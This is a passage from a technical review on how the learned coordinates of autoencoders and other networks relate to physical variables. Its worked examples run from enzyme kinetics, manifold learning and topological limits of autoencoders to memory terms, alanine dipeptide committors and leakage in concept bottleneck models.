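The team then used geometric harmonics to fit the map between the learned coordinates (φ₁, φ₃, φ₉) and (κ₁, κ₂, π) on 7,000 runs. On the other 3,000, the predicted values were close to the true ones. They also trained a network with five layers of 30 units for each direction, with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁶, or a typical error of 0.001. If the parameters were in their original units, that error is small but not negligible, because their standard deviation in these data is only about 0.02 to 0.03. The Jacobian determinant was not close to zero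 at any of the 10,000 points, and the researchers took the successful training in both directions as evidence that the map has an inverse over the whole data set.

The result shows that the learned coordinates are equivalent to Yeung's three combinations, but other sets would pass the same tests. One such set is κ₁, [E]k_f,2 and π, because [E]k_f,2 is κ₂ divided by π. It is also impossible to tell from the data whether the learned coordinates represent κ₁ or [E]k_f,1. In the study, k_r,1 is 19 and k_cat,1 is 6,700, so κ₁ is within 0.3% of [E]k_f,1 and the two vary together. An experimenter could separate them by choosing rate constants for which the enzyme often releases the substrate before the first reaction.

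The study's prediction error of at most 0.1% comes from a separate experiment. The researchers chose 5,000 new triplets of κ₁, κ₂ and π within 20% of their usual values and predicted the concentration of S₂ directly from them, using 4,000 triplets for training and 1,000 for testing. This confirms that three readable numbers are enough to predict the output accurately, but it doesn't test the translation, because the prediction did not use the learned coordinates φ₁, φ₃ and φ₉. In another experiment, the researchers used the Nyström extension to place 100 new concentration records among the learned coordinates, then estimated κ₁, κ₂ and π from the resulting values of φ₁, φ₃ and φ₉.

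### Separating what matters from what does not

Knowing κ₁, κ₂ and π does not determine the six rate constants, so an experimenter may also want to know which changes to the constants do not affect the output. Evangelou and colleagues illustrate this with the function exp(−p₁p₂/2). Its output depends only on the product p₁p₂, so the settings (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the same value. A setting's position on the curve of equal outputs is given by a second combination, p₁² − p₂², which is −3 for (1, 2) and 3 for (2, 1).

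The gradients of the two combinations are (p₂, p₁) and (2p₁, −2p₂). Their inner product is 2p₁p₂ − 2p₁p₂ = 0, so the two families of curves cross at right angles. (Apart from a factor of 2, these are the u and v of the ring example. They do no harm here if p₁ and p₂ are positive, since no two opposite points are then possible.)

To learn such combinations from data, the team designed a network called a conformal autoencoder. They tested it on a simpler reaction with one phosphate and three rate constants, whose output depends only on

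k_eff = E_tot k_f k_cat/(k_r + k_cat),

where E_tot is the total amount of enzyme. The data were 2,000 settings of the constants, with the output recorded at five moments. The network has three parts:

- an encoder that turns the three rate constants into ν₁, ν₂ and ν₃;
- a decoder that turns ν₁, ν₂ and ν₃ back into the rate constants;
- an estimator that predicts the output from ν₁ alone.

Training alternates between two losses. One is the error of the estimator. The other is the error of the decoder plus a penalty,

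α Σ ⟨∇νᵢ, ∇νⱼ⟩²,

with one term for every pair of learned combinations and α = 33. The estimator only succeeds if ν₁ contains everything that affects the output, and the decoder only succeeds if ν₂ and ν₃ contain the rest. On their own, these two demands would still allow the network to use ν₂ + ν₁ in place of ν₂. The penalty rules out such mixtures by pushing the gradients towards right angles.

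After training, ν₁ was one-to-one with both k_eff and the coordinate from diffusion maps. Holding ν₁ fixed while varying ν₂ and ν₃ made the decoder produce a surface of rate constants that all give the same output. An engineer could search that surface for rate constants that are better in some other respect.

The combinations that do not affect the output, such as ν₂, are harder to interpret. Replacing ν₂ by ν₂ + ν₂³ preserves every right angle, so the values of ν₂ have no fixed meaning. Measuring one rate constant in different units also changes which directions are perpendicular. With three or more parameters, a fully perpendicular set that includes a given combination does not always exist, and training can then make the penalty small but not zero. These problems have little effect on ν₁, because the output determines it up to a relabelling.

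The researchers also recovered k_eff without a neural network, by looking for functions that vary smoothly with both the rate constants and the recorded output. The first such function was one-to-one with k_eff even after they replaced half the output measurements with random noise.

### Short formulas that explain little

An expert may have no candidates to offer. Symbolic regression seems a natural substitute, since it could search for formulas that express the learned coordinates in terms of the rate constants. Evangelou and colleagues tried this for the six-constant model, after rescaling all the quantities to lie between −1 and 1. The second of the three formulas it found was

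0.455 (k_f,1 − k_f,2).

The first formula was also a simple sum, and the third had a few quadratic terms. All three fitted quite accurately, but the researchers judged them "almost as mechanistically uninterpretable" as the learned coordinates.

Part of the reason is that each rate constant varied by only 10% either way, and almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over such a narrow range. A straight-line approximation to π is wrong by less than 0.5% anywhere in the data, but it doesn't represent the competition between reacting and letting go, which gives π its meaning. It also fails outside the range. If k_r,2 tripled, π would fall from 0.36 to 0.16, while the straight line would give a negative probability.

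Even an accurate, short formula can contain a spurious term. The first formula gives k_cat,1 the same weight as the other constants, but by the study's numbers, a 10% change in k_cat,1 alters κ₁ by less than 0.03%. The term therefore cannot reflect a real influence of that size and may be a labelling error. A chemist who knew the mechanism would notice the discrepancy, but it can't be detected from the fit alone.

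### Choosing from a dictionary

One compromise is to let an algorithm choose from a list of quantities that already have a meaning. Meila, Koelle and Zhang (2018), in *A regression approach for explaining manifold embedding coordinates*, call such a list a dictionary. The expert can then list every quantity that seems relevant, rather than having to name exactly the right number of candidates.

The method relies on the chain rule. Suppose a learned coordinate φ is some unknown function h of two dictionary entries g₁ and g₂. Then at every data point

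∇φ = (∂h/∂g₁) ∇g₁ + (∂h/∂g₂) ∇g₂.

However complicated h is, the gradient of φ is a weighted sum of the gradients of g₁ and g₂. If φ = g₁²g₂, for example, the weights are 2g₁g₂ and g₁². They change from point to point, but the same two entries appear everywhere. The algorithm therefore never has to find h. It looks for weights βᵢⱼ, one for each data point i and each entry j, that minimise

½ Σᵢ ‖∇φ(xᵢ) − Σⱼ βᵢⱼ ∇gⱼ(xᵢ)‖² + λ Σⱼ √(Σᵢ βᵢⱼ²).

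The first part is the error of the weighted sums. The second is a penalty that groups all the weights of one entry, so an entry tends to be kept or dropped at all points together. As λ grows, more entries are dropped, and the researchers usually stop increasing it when the number left equals the intrinsic dimension. They first rescale the entries, since otherwise an entry could be penalized less just because it is in smaller units.

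The examples are simulated molecules, and the dictionary consists of torsions, the angles by which parts of a molecule twist around a bond. Toluene, a ring of carbon atoms with a methyl group attached, has 15 atoms and therefore 45 position coordinates. But its shapes form a one-dimensional loop, and the torsion of the methyl group gives the position on that loop.

Zhang, Koelle and Meilă (2023), in *Dictionary-based Manifold Learning*, removed the learned coordinates altogether. Around each chosen data point, they apply a version of principal component analysis to the neighbours, which gives the flat surface that best fits the data there. They then look for dictionary entries whose gradients together span this flat surface at every point. The computation takes much less time, because the selection needs only a small sample of points. They used 100 of 50,000 molecular shapes and repeated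 the selection 25 times with different samples:

| Molecule | Intrinsic dimension | Torsions in the dictionary | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toluene | 1 | 30 | one of the six torsions around the methyl bond, every time |
| Ethanol | 2 | 12 | the same pair every time, one around each of two bonds |
| Malonaldehyde | 2 | 12 | one torsion from each of two groups, 24 times out of 25 |

Several torsions around the same bond are almost interchangeable, so the toluene result is a group of six rather than a single torsion. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method finds the right entries with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow, provided that only one selection from the dictionary works and that its gradients are not too similar to those of the other entries. The toluene dictionary does not meet the first condition, so the theorem does not explain why the method still chose sensibly.

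Spanning the flat surface at a point is the same as having a Jacobian with a non-zero determinant there, so the selection has the same weakness as the Jacobian test. If the dictionary contained u and v, the algorithm could choose them on the ring, although they do not distinguish opposite points. The algorithm also keeps the last entries to survive the penalty, even if they are poor choices. If the toluene dictionary lacked the methyl torsions, the algorithm would still return one of the remaining torsions, and only a held-out fit in both directions would show whether that torsion determines the molecule's shape.

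## When does no two-way map exist?

A two-way map requires two sets of variables that contain the same information and label the states in compatible ways. Otherwise, a map can at most run in one direction or work only for some states. A test can also miss a map that exists, because of noise or because nobody has proposed the right physical quantities.

### When one set contains more than the other

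Suppose an autoencoder trained on pendulum videos stores the angle θ, the angular velocity ω and the brightness of a lamp in the background. A probe can recover θ and ω perfectly by ignoring the brightness, but no function of θ and ω predicts the brightness better than guessing its average. Only a fit from the physical variables to the learned ones reveals that the learned variables contain something extra.

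Counting the variables does not always reveal the extra information. If the lamp is only ever on or off, a network can store two copies of the pendulum's ring side by side in a plane, one for each setting. There are two learned variables and two physical ones, and the probes still work perfectly, but every pendulum state corresponds to two points in the plane. Martini and colleagues treat accurate probes as confirmation that their learned variables are correct. Their videos have no lamp, and the ring they found also supports their learned variables, but the probes alone would not have ruled out a lamp.

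Sometimes the learned variables lack information that the physical variables contain. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) describes an autoencoder trained on single frames of a pendulum. The arm passes through the same positions on the way out and on the way back, so the autoencoder maps both halves of each period to the same learned values, in opposite order. The angle and velocity determine the learned values, but the learned values are not enough to recover which way the arm is moving.

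A model whose learned variable depends on position alone cannot forecast an arm's motion, because it predicts the same future whether the arm is moving left or right from the same position. Li, Moyer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identify Then Realize* that if such a variable predicts its own future exactly, then under suitable conditions it has the same value at every position the arm could reach next, so it cannot distinguish those positions.

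But a model can predict its own future perfectly and still have lost information. Take the spring with dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, and the variables u = x² − y² and v = 2xy, which are the same for opposite states. The chain rule gives

du/dt = 2v,  dv/dt = −2u.

This model is closed, but the sign of x cannot be recovered from it. Li and colleagues also consider contrastive training, which, like DySIB, rewards a network for identifying each state's true future among decoys. They show that, for states spread evenly round a ring, an encoder that doubles the angle, and so merges opposite states, can achieve the same loss as one that keeps them apart.

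### Separating shared from private information

Often each set of variables contains information that the other lacks, so neither can be mapped to the other even though they share a lot. In *On Learning What to Learn*, Sroczynski, Koronaki and colleagues (2024) separate the shared part with alternating diffusion, a method that Roy Lederman and Ronen Talmon developed and demonstrated with two cameras and three rotating toys. Both cameras capture a bulldog, from different sides, but only camera 1 captures a Yoda figure and only camera 2 captures a rabbit. The method recovers the bulldog's orientation without anyone marking which pixels show the bulldog.

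It uses a random walk over the recorded moments, much like diffusion maps, but each step has two hops. The first hop goes to a moment when camera 1 recorded a similar picture, so the bulldog and Yoda have nearly the same orientations as before, but the rabbit may have turned to any position. The second hop goes to a moment when camera 2 recorded a similar picture, so the bulldog and the rabbit stay roughly in place while Yoda may have turned. Only the bulldog's orientation changes little over both hops. The method multiplies the two cameras' tables of hopping probabilities and uses the leading eigenvectors of the product as coordinates.

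Sroczynski and colleagues replaced the toy examples with three simulated systems: a chemical reaction on a surface that repeats a regular cycle (X), a similar reaction with periodic forcing (Y), and the chaotic Lorenz system (Z). Sensor 1 records the surface coverage of reactant A in X and in Y. Sensor 2 records the surface coverage of reactant B in X and one variable of Z. Each sensor also supplies an earlier reading of both its quantities, so it has four channels. Alternating diffusion returned two shared coordinates, which matched the states of X one-to-one. The researchers then sorted the channels using the test that detects harmonics in diffusion maps. In each sensor, the two channels from X were smooth functions of the shared coordinates and the other two were not.

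The researchers could now learn a function from one sensor to the other, predicting B's coverage in X from A's present and earlier coverage. With 50 training samples, they report an error of 0.096 for averaging the nearest neighbours, 0.013 for geometric harmonics and 0.00038 for a small neural network. These figures are hard to interpret because the stated formula divides the largest error by the number of test values, 200, so the first figure would imply an error of about 19 in a coverage that cannot exceed 1. When sensor 2 recorded X a quarter of a cycle later than sensor 1, the same procedure produced a forecasting model for X.

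The task is harder when every channel mixes shared and private information. Suppose sensor 2 reports a = x + z and b = x − z, where x is shared and z is private. If we know from sensor 1 that x = 3, neither a nor b is known, but they must add up to 6. The readings could be (4, 2), (7, −1) or any other point on the line a + b = 6, which is called a level set. When Sroczynski and colleagues mixed their channels with random weights, alternating diffusion still recovered X, but they could no longer predict any channel of one sensor from the other, only the level set.

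They recovered the private part with a modified diffusion map, in which the similarity of two readings of sensor 1 is

exp(−‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖²/ε² − ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²/ε).

Here s is the reading, c is the shared coordinates at that moment, and ε is a small number. Dividing by ε² gives differences in c more weight, so the first eigenvectors describe what is shared and later ones describe what is private. The first and second eigenvectors followed X, and the third and eighth followed Y.

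The same procedure could compare learned variables with physical ones, treating each set as a sensor. It would work only if the parts private to each set varied independently of everything else. If the lamp behind the pendulum brightened whenever the arm swung fast, the method would count the lamp's brightness as shared.

### Why a loop does not fit on a line

Reaction X repeats a single cycle, so its states form a one-dimensional loop. Alternating diffusion nevertheless needed two coordinates, because no continuous number can label a loop one-to-one. To see why, let e(θ) be the number given to the point at angle θ on a circle, and let

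D(θ) = e(θ) − e(θ + 180°).

Adding 180° to θ swaps the two terms, so D(θ + 180°) = −D(θ). If D is not zero at θ, it changes sign between θ and θ + 180°, and because D is continuous, it must pass through zero. Where D is zero, two opposite points have the same number.

A continuous encoder that reduces a circle to one variable must give some pair of opposite points the same value, and the decoder can return only one point for both. On a circle of radius 1, opposite points are a distance 2 apart, so the decoder must miss one of them by at least 1, however large the network or the data set. In *Autoencoding Dynamics*, Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) show more generally that the worst error cannot fall below some positive value when the states form a finite shape without edges and the bottleneck has only as many variables as the shape has dimensions. But they also prove that the average error can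 be as small as one likes, because the failure can be confined to a tiny region. Since training minimises the average error, the failure may not show up in the loss. If the bottleneck has fewer variables than the intrinsic dimension, the worst error has a positive minimum in every patch of states, however small the patch.

Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, trained a one-variable autoencoder on points from a circle. The network cut the circle open at one point, where the error was about 1,000 times its typical size. When the training data contained few points from one part of the circle, the cut moved there. The problem disappeared with two learned variables. Floryan and Graham (2021), in *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics*, trained their network on only 20 points, all of which it reconstructed very well. A gap in the reconstruction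 appeared when they tested the network on 10,000 points.

A small cut can remove an important feature of the dynamics from a learned model. Kvalheim and Sontag trained a one-variable model of the equation dθ/dt = sin 2θ on a circle, which has resting points at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Their encoder was one-to-one except at a cut covering about half a percent of the circle. The cut happened to fall at 0°, and the learned model had no resting point there.

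The simplest fix is to add a dimension. The pair (cos θ, sin θ) identifies every point of the circle uniquely and changes continuously around it. A stronger version of Whitney's theorem guarantees that 2n coordinates are enough for any smooth n-dimensional shape, so two are enough for a circle.

Floryan and Graham instead divide the states into overlapping patches and give each patch its own autoencoder. With three patches, they needed only one variable per patch to describe a rotating spiral wave recorded as 20,402 numbers. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes flame fronts among other things, six patches with three variables each gave about a tenth of the reconstruction error of a single autoencoder with six variables. But translating such a model into physical variables would require a separate map for each patch.

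The pendulum's cylinder contains loops too, yet it fits in a plane without a third coordinate. Use θ as a direction and ω + c as the distance from the centre:

x = (ω + c) cos θ,  y = (ω + c) sin θ.

The constant c must be larger than the fastest backward speed in the data, so that the distance is always positive. Fast backward rotations lie near the hole in the middle and fast forward ones near the outer edge. The direction of the point (x, y) gives θ, and subtracting c from its distance to the centre gives ω. This works because a cylinder has two open ends, so one can be widened and the other narrowed until the surface lies flat. A sphere cannot be flattened this way because it has no open end.

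The way a physical variable is written can reintroduce the problem. An angle measured from −180° to 180° jumps between those two values when the arm passes the upright position. A network trained to output this angle has to pass through the values in between, so for some nearly upright arms its output will be near 0°, the angle of an arm hanging down. Training it to output cos θ and sin θ instead solves this without changing the learned variables.

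### Maps that magnify errors

A one-to-one map can still be useless in practice. Let p be a physical variable and k = p³ a learned one. Each value of k gives exactly one value of p, its cube root. But if the true value of k is 0 and the network returns 0.001, the computed p is 0.1, an error a hundred times larger. Near k = 1, the same error in k changes p by only about 0.0003. Li and colleagues use a cube to show that a one-to-one map need not be a change of coordinates. The cube's slope is zero at p = 0, so its inverse is not smooth there.

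According to *On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics* (2026), decoding can also amplify errors in the learned variables, particularly in long forecasts. The decoded error is at most the reconstruction error plus L times the error in the learned variables, where L is the largest factor by which the decoder stretches small differences. With L = 100, an error of 0.001 in the learned variables could become 0.1 after decoding.

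Magnification can also end in a complete loss of information. If an instrument measures only the spring's position x, its velocity y follows from x and an earlier reading x₀ taken a time Δ before:

y = (x cos Δ − x₀)/sin Δ.

In these units a full period is 2π. With readings a quarter of a period apart, sin Δ is 1 and an error in x₀ carries over unchanged. At 1% of a period, the error grows about 16-fold. At half a period, sin Δ is 0 and the formula cannot be used. As Li and colleagues point out, each reading is then the previous one with its sign reversed, so even infinitely many readings would not determine the velocity.

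### New regimes

For swings of less than 90°, the sideways distance of a pendulum's bob and its rate of change determine the pendulum's state, and a two-way map between these two variables and the learned ones would pass every test. The map fails for larger swings because both variables can have the same values when the arm is at 60° as when it is at 120°.

Data from a single orbit are especially limited. If the spring always has the same energy, its phase (how far it is through its cycle) determines both position and velocity. At a different energy, the same phase goes with a different position and velocity. Li and colleagues therefore warn that variables that can tell states apart along one trajectory may not be able to tell all states apart.

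The number of possible states can also change. For example, a learned variable might be computed from pictures of a column at rest under a slowly increasing load. At first the column stays straight and gets slightly shorter, so the load and the picture determine each other. At a critical load the column buckles to the left or the right. This is a bifurcation, a point at which the number or type of resting states changes. Beyond it, each load has two possible pictures, which no one could have predicted from the earlier data.

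A low average error doesn't guarantee that a learned model's less typical motions also occur in the physical system. *Identifying recurrent flows in high-dimensional dissipative chaos from low-dimensional embeddings* (2026) used an autoencoder with 192 learned variables and an average reconstruction error of 1% to search a chaotic flow for motions that repeat exactly. In 16 cases, a repeating motion in the learned variables did not lead to one in the physical equations. The search ended instead at a flow that almost repeats. There may be no exactly repeating flow nearby, or the search may have got stuck before reaching one.

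A forecast can also reach learned values for which there is no recorded state. *PDE-Free Mass-Constrained Learning of Complex Systems with Hidden States* (Viola, Della Pia and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the movement of a simulated crowd in diffusion-map coordinates, then converts each predicted point back into a map of crowd density by taking a weighted average of the nearest recorded densities. The average keeps the total number of people constant and never gives a negative density, but it cannot give a density higher than any in the records.

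### Noise and chance

Noise keeps both fits from being exact. If a physical quantity has variance 1 and its measurement adds noise of variance 0.1, even a perfect map has an R² of at most 0.91. A missing variable could produce the same score, but repeated measurements help distinguish the two causes. Averaging ten readings of the same state reduces the noise variance to 0.01 and raises the limit to 0.99, but it does not reduce the error from a missing variable.

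In a stochastic system, the scatter may be real but irrelevant to a given forecast. Two of the simulated epidemic networks could have the same fraction of infected people and the same fraction of links between healthy people, yet differ in who knows whom. Learned coordinates computed from such details would then differ too, so no function of the two fractions could reproduce them exactly. If adding the learned coordinates to the physical variables does not improve the forecast, the physical variables are sufficient for it, even without an exact two-way map.

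### When nobody has the right candidate

A test can only include quantities that someone thought of. A network trained on videos of moving balls, some of them electrically charged, could infer the charge from how the balls attract and repel each other, but an expert who proposed only sizes, masses and speeds would find no match for it. The unmatched variables of the double pendulum may also be meaningful. Martini and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't be used when the right physical coordinates are unknown.

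A researcher can still test whether an unmatched variable carries information. If holding it fixed makes predictions worse, the model uses it. If networks trained from different random weights all contain it, up to a change of coordinates, it probably comes from the data rather than an accident of training, though it could still describe something uninteresting, such as the lamp.

### An order for the checks

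Cheap explanations should come first, since noise or a badly written angle can look like missing information.

1. Measure some states repeatedly. If the map's errors are no larger than the differences between repeats, better measurements have to come before any conclusion.
2. Write angles as sines and cosines, fit both directions and plot where the errors occur. Large errors along a narrow seam suggest a loop that has been cut open. An extra learned variable should remove them.
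3. Look for regions where the map shrinks some direction almost to nothing. If the errors there fall as the noise falls, the problem is conditioning.
4. If large errors remain across many states, compare the two directions to see which set lacks something. If neighbouring inputs go with a few distinct answers, the missing item may be as small as a sign. A continuous range of answers suggests a whole missing variable.
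5. Add earlier readings and further candidates to the set that lacks something. If a learned variable still has no match but the predictions need it, record it as unexplained.
6. If both directions work, test them again at new energies, loads or other conditions before using the map there.

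## What does it cost to predict from readable variables only?

When a two-way map exists between the learned and physical variables, a researcher can rewrite the model in physical variables and get the same predictions from the same number of variables, though the equations may be longer. Predictions become less accurate when the readable variables leave out something that affects the system's future.

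Take a system with two variables,

dx/dt = −x + y,  dy/dt = −y,

where x is a concentration that a chemist can measure and y is something nobody has identified. The states (1, 0) and (1, 2) have the same x, but x falls at a rate of 1 from the first and rises at a rate of 1 from the second. A model that receives only x must give the same answer for both. If the two states are equally common, the answer with the smallest squared error is that x stays constant, which is wrong every time. More data or a larger network would not help.

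The error from leaving out y depends on how far ahead the chemist forecasts. The exact solution is x(t) = (x₀ + y₀t)e^(−t), so an error of 1 in the starting value of y changes the forecast by te^(−t). This change is 0.37 after one unit of time but only 0.03 after five, because both variables decay to zero. If the chemist needs the concentration to within 0.05, x alone is enough to forecast five units ahead but not one.

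### How an omitted variable turns into memory

In this example y affects x, but x does not affect y. When the influence runs both ways, the past values of x matter too. Consider

dx/dt = ax + by,  dy/dt = cx − ky,

where k is the rate at which y decays on its own. To eliminate y, treat x(t) as known and solve the second equation. Multiplying it by e^(kt) and integrating from 0 to t gives

y(t) = e^(−kt) y(0) + c ∫₀ᵗ e^(−k(t−s)) x(s) ds.

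Substituting this into the first equation gives

dx/dt = ax(t) + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(−k(t−s)) x(s) ds + b e^(−kt) y(0).

The integral is the memory term, because each past value x(s) changed y and part of that change still affects x. The integral has the factor bc, so there is memory only if x and y each influence the other. The last term contains the starting value of y, which someone who observes only x does not know.

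The physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori showed in the 1960s that the same structure appears in nonlinear systems and for any choice of retained variables. In the Mori–Zwanzig formalism, the rate of change of the retained variables has three parts: one depends on their present values, one on their history, and one on the unknown initial state of everything else. The equation is exact, but computing the last two parts is usually as hard as simulating the full system, so modellers approximate them.

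Memory can be short enough to ignore. With friction, the spring from the earlier examples follows dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x − ky. Without friction, k = 0 and the memory never fades. With k = 10, values of x from more than about 0.3 time units ago contribute little. Since x barely changes in that time, the memory integral is close to x/10 and the equation becomes dx/dt ≈ −0.1x. The exact slow decay rate is 0.101, so position alone gives a good model once the velocity has settled.

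If the memory is too long to ignore, a modeller can supply the history directly, for example as a list of past readings. Another option is to treat the unknown influences as random noise and predict probabilities. The modeller can also add variables. In the linear system, the integral itself can serve as one:

m(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−k(t−s)) x(s) ds,  dm/dt = x − km.

Apart from the fading y(0) term, x and m form a closed model. The variable m is a weighted sum of recent values of x, so its meaning is clear even if nobody finds out what y is.

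### A molecule with two familiar angles

Alanine dipeptide is a molecule of 22 atoms that chemists use as a standard test case. They usually describe its shape by two torsion angles, φ and ψ, around neighbouring bonds in its backbone. In a vacuum, it has two long-lived shapes and rarely switches between them. A reaction coordinate is a quantity, or a small set of quantities, that tracks the progress of such a change.

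Researchers test reaction coordinates with the committor q, the probability that a simulation started from a given arrangement of atoms reaches the second shape before the first. If φ and ψ are sufficient, all arrangements with the same φ and ψ must have the same q. To check this, researchers choose values of φ and ψ that seem to be halfway between the two shapes, collect many arrangements with those values, and run repeated simulations from each with random starting velocities. About half the simulations from every arrangement should reach each shape first. If φ and ψ leave out a variable that affects the outcome, some arrangements nearly always lead to one shape and others to the other, though the average over all arrangements may still be one half.

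Peter Bolhuis, Christoph Dellago and David Chandler showed in 2000 that φ and ψ are an inaccurate reaction coordinate for this molecule. A third angle, θ, also matters. It measures the twist of the peptide bond next to φ, and in the transition states it falls as φ rises. Comparing only the two stable shapes would miss this angle, because θ is close to 0° in both. *Learning reaction coordinates via cross-entropy minimization* (2020) fitted a weighted sum of many candidate quantities to committor data. The sines of φ and θ had the largest weights, and ψ ranked only sixth. *Explaining reaction coordinates of alanine dipeptide isomerization obtained from deep neural networks* (2022) estimated q from 100 simulations per arrangement. Arrangements with q near one half were scattered widely when plotted by φ and ψ but fell along a clear line when plotted by φ and θ.

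In 2005, Ao Ma and Aaron Dinner automated the search. Their program used a genetic algorithm to choose a few quantities from a long list and a neural network to predict the committor from them. For the molecule in water, they found that the reaction coordinate also needs a quantity that describes the solvent, which no set of angles within the molecule can supply.

Kang, Trizio and Parrinello (2024), in *Computing the Committor with the Committor*, measured how much each choice of variables loses in a vacuum. They trained networks to minimise

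K[q] = ⟨|∇q|²⟩,

the squared gradient of q averaged over the arrangements that occur at equilibrium, with q fixed at 0 in one stable shape and 1 in the other. The true committor has the smallest possible K, so a lower value means a better approximation.

| Inputs to the network | Lowest K found (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|
| φ | 8.8 |
| φ, ψ | 7.6 |
| φ, θ | 3.4 |
| φ, ψ, θ | 2.7 |
| φ, ψ, θ and a fourth angle, ω | 2.6 |
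| 45 distances between atoms | 1.1 |
| Height of one oxygen atom above a plane | 1.2 |

The transition rate is proportional to the minimum of K. If 1.1 is close to the true minimum, a model restricted to φ and ψ would overestimate the rate by a factor of about seven. Replacing ψ with θ would reduce that factor to about three without adding a variable.

The last row is derived from the network that takes 45 distances as input. Kang and colleagues ranked the distances by how strongly q responded to each one, scaled by how much that distance varied near the transition. The top two both depended on where an oxygen atom lay relative to a plane through three other atoms. So they tried the oxygen's height above that plane as the only input, and K came to 1.2, the same as for all 45 distances within the error of about 0.1. This one readable number therefore predicts practically as well as the number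 the network learned from 45 distances. If anything, the comparison slightly favors the larger network, because the values come from the data used for fitting.

### Paying with history, noise or velocities

*Computing committors via Mahalanobis diffusion maps with enhanced sampling data* (2022) finds that two familiar angles are enough to explore the molecule's possible shapes, but at least three angles are needed to describe how it changes from one shape to another.

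Past values can make up for a poor choice of variable. *Learning molecular dynamics with simple language model built upon long short-term memory* trained a network that carries a running summary of its past inputs. Given only the sine of φ or only the sine of ψ over time, the network reproduced the equilibrium probabilities and transition rates. These are averages, so they don't show that the network could predict how one particular arrangement would evolve.

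*Kinetically Consistent Coarse Graining Using Kernel-Based Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition* kept the angles φ and ψ for the molecule in water and learned an average force plus random noise whose strength depends on both angles. It treated these angles as adequate for the dynamics. This can be consistent with the committor results if the omitted motions are fast compared with the long stays in each stable shape, so that their effects average out.

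*Energy-Based Coarse-Graining in Molecular Dynamics* (Stupp and Koutsourelakis, 2025) also treats the omitted part as random, but it models equilibrium shapes instead of motion. It keeps the positions of backbone atoms chosen in advance and draws the positions of the remaining atoms from a distribution with a single peak. This works only if the chosen atoms distinguish all the separate stable shapes, because a single peak cannot properly represent two preferred arrangements of the remaining atoms for the same backbone.

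When friction is weak, the direction of motion also affects the outcome. *Iterative Neural Variational Solver of Committor Function in Under-damped Langevin Dynamics* (2026) therefore computes the committor from φ, θ and the rates at which they change. Simulations that started from predicted transition states confirmed its accuracy. All four variables are readable, but adding the rates doubles the number of variables.

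### What newer learned variables add

For large molecules, adding readable variables soon requires a lot of computation. *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025), a review, explains that each simple angle or distance captures only a few of the motions that matter, while the computation required by many sampling methods rises steeply with the number of variables. One learned variable can combine many motions. Chemists call such quantities collective variables, whether a person or a network defines them.

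Recent networks work without hand-picked input variables. In *Committors without Descriptors*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which treats atoms as connected points, on the positions of alanine dipeptide's ten heavy atoms. The network converged within four rounds of simulation and training. The resulting free energy, which indicates how common each shape is, closely matched a reference simulation that used φ and ψ, so the network's advantage here is that it saves the work of choosing variables. *From Atoms to Dynamics* (2025) used the same architecture for two short peptides, a chemical reaction and the folding of a small protein.

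These studies interpret their networks by moving each atom slightly in the calculation and measuring how much the output changes. For alanine dipeptide, the four most influential atoms in the 2026 study were the ones closely related to φ and θ. This shows which part of the molecule matters, but a chemist still has to work out which angle or distance to define there.

*Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) describes the usual next step, fitting the committor with a few quantities from a library of candidates. The fit can only find quantities in that library. *Asymmetric Nature of MscL Opening Revealed by Molecular Dynamics Simulations* uses this approach for a bacterial channel that opens under tension. It describes the committor as an ideal but not transparent reaction coordinate, and fits it with a weighted combination of structural features.

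A formula can sometimes replace a neural network. *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* (2026) studied retinal, a molecule that twists around a double bond. The researchers trained a network with 797,185 parameters, picked the four most important features, and used symbolic regression to write the committor as a formula in those features.

*A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* compares two networks that differ only in their inputs. The network that received distances and angles, which are readable but numerous, reproduced the committor more accurately than the reference network. The paper ranks the inputs by replacing one at a time with random values and measuring how much the error grows.

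Whether a learned variable resembles a familiar one can also depend on how the data are prepared. *Learning collective variables that preserve transition rates* (2025) tested different ways of aligning a molecule before training. With one alignment method, the learned variable correlated strongly with the molecule's dihedral angle.

### Models that predict through named concepts

In image classification, researchers can choose which readable variables a model uses by building a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and co-workers introduced in 2020. The network first estimates concepts that people have named and labelled, such as the colour of a bird's wing. It then predicts the answer, such as the species, from these estimates alone. Each concept c has its own component z in the bottleneck, so a user who spots a wrong estimate can correct it and see how the answer changes.

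Concept bottleneck models often seem to be as accurate as standard networks. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) report that one identified 77.6% of bird species correctly, against 77.4% for a standard network. But another of their tests shows that such a model can predict from more than its named concepts. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the named concepts were an object's colour and size, and the task was to identify its shape. The model was right 100% of the time, although colour and size are poor predictors of shape.

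The explanation is leakage, meaning that the components contain information besides their concepts. Suppose a positive z means that an object is red. The network can then use 2.1 for red cubes and 2.7 for red balls, since both values mean "red". Training allows this because it requires only that c can be recovered from z, which is what a probe tests.

Almudévar and colleagues add the reverse requirement, that z be predictable from c. In their minimal concept bottleneck model, a small extra network makes this prediction, and a penalty pulls z towards it. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 for yes and −3 for no. The encoder also adds random noise to z, which makes small coded differences harder to read. This is a form of the information bottleneck. If both requirements hold, each component of z has a two-way map to its concept.

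The leakage measurement compared two classifiers, one trained to predict an unnamed property from the true concepts and the other from the concepts together with all the components. Leakage is the share of the uncertainty about the property that the components remove beyond what the concepts already explain. The table gives the results for the strongest penalty.

| Task | Accuracy: standard network | Accuracy: concept bottleneck | Accuracy: minimal version | Leakage: concept bottleneck | Leakage: minimal version |
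|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object shape (Shapes3D) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Object shape (MPI3D) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
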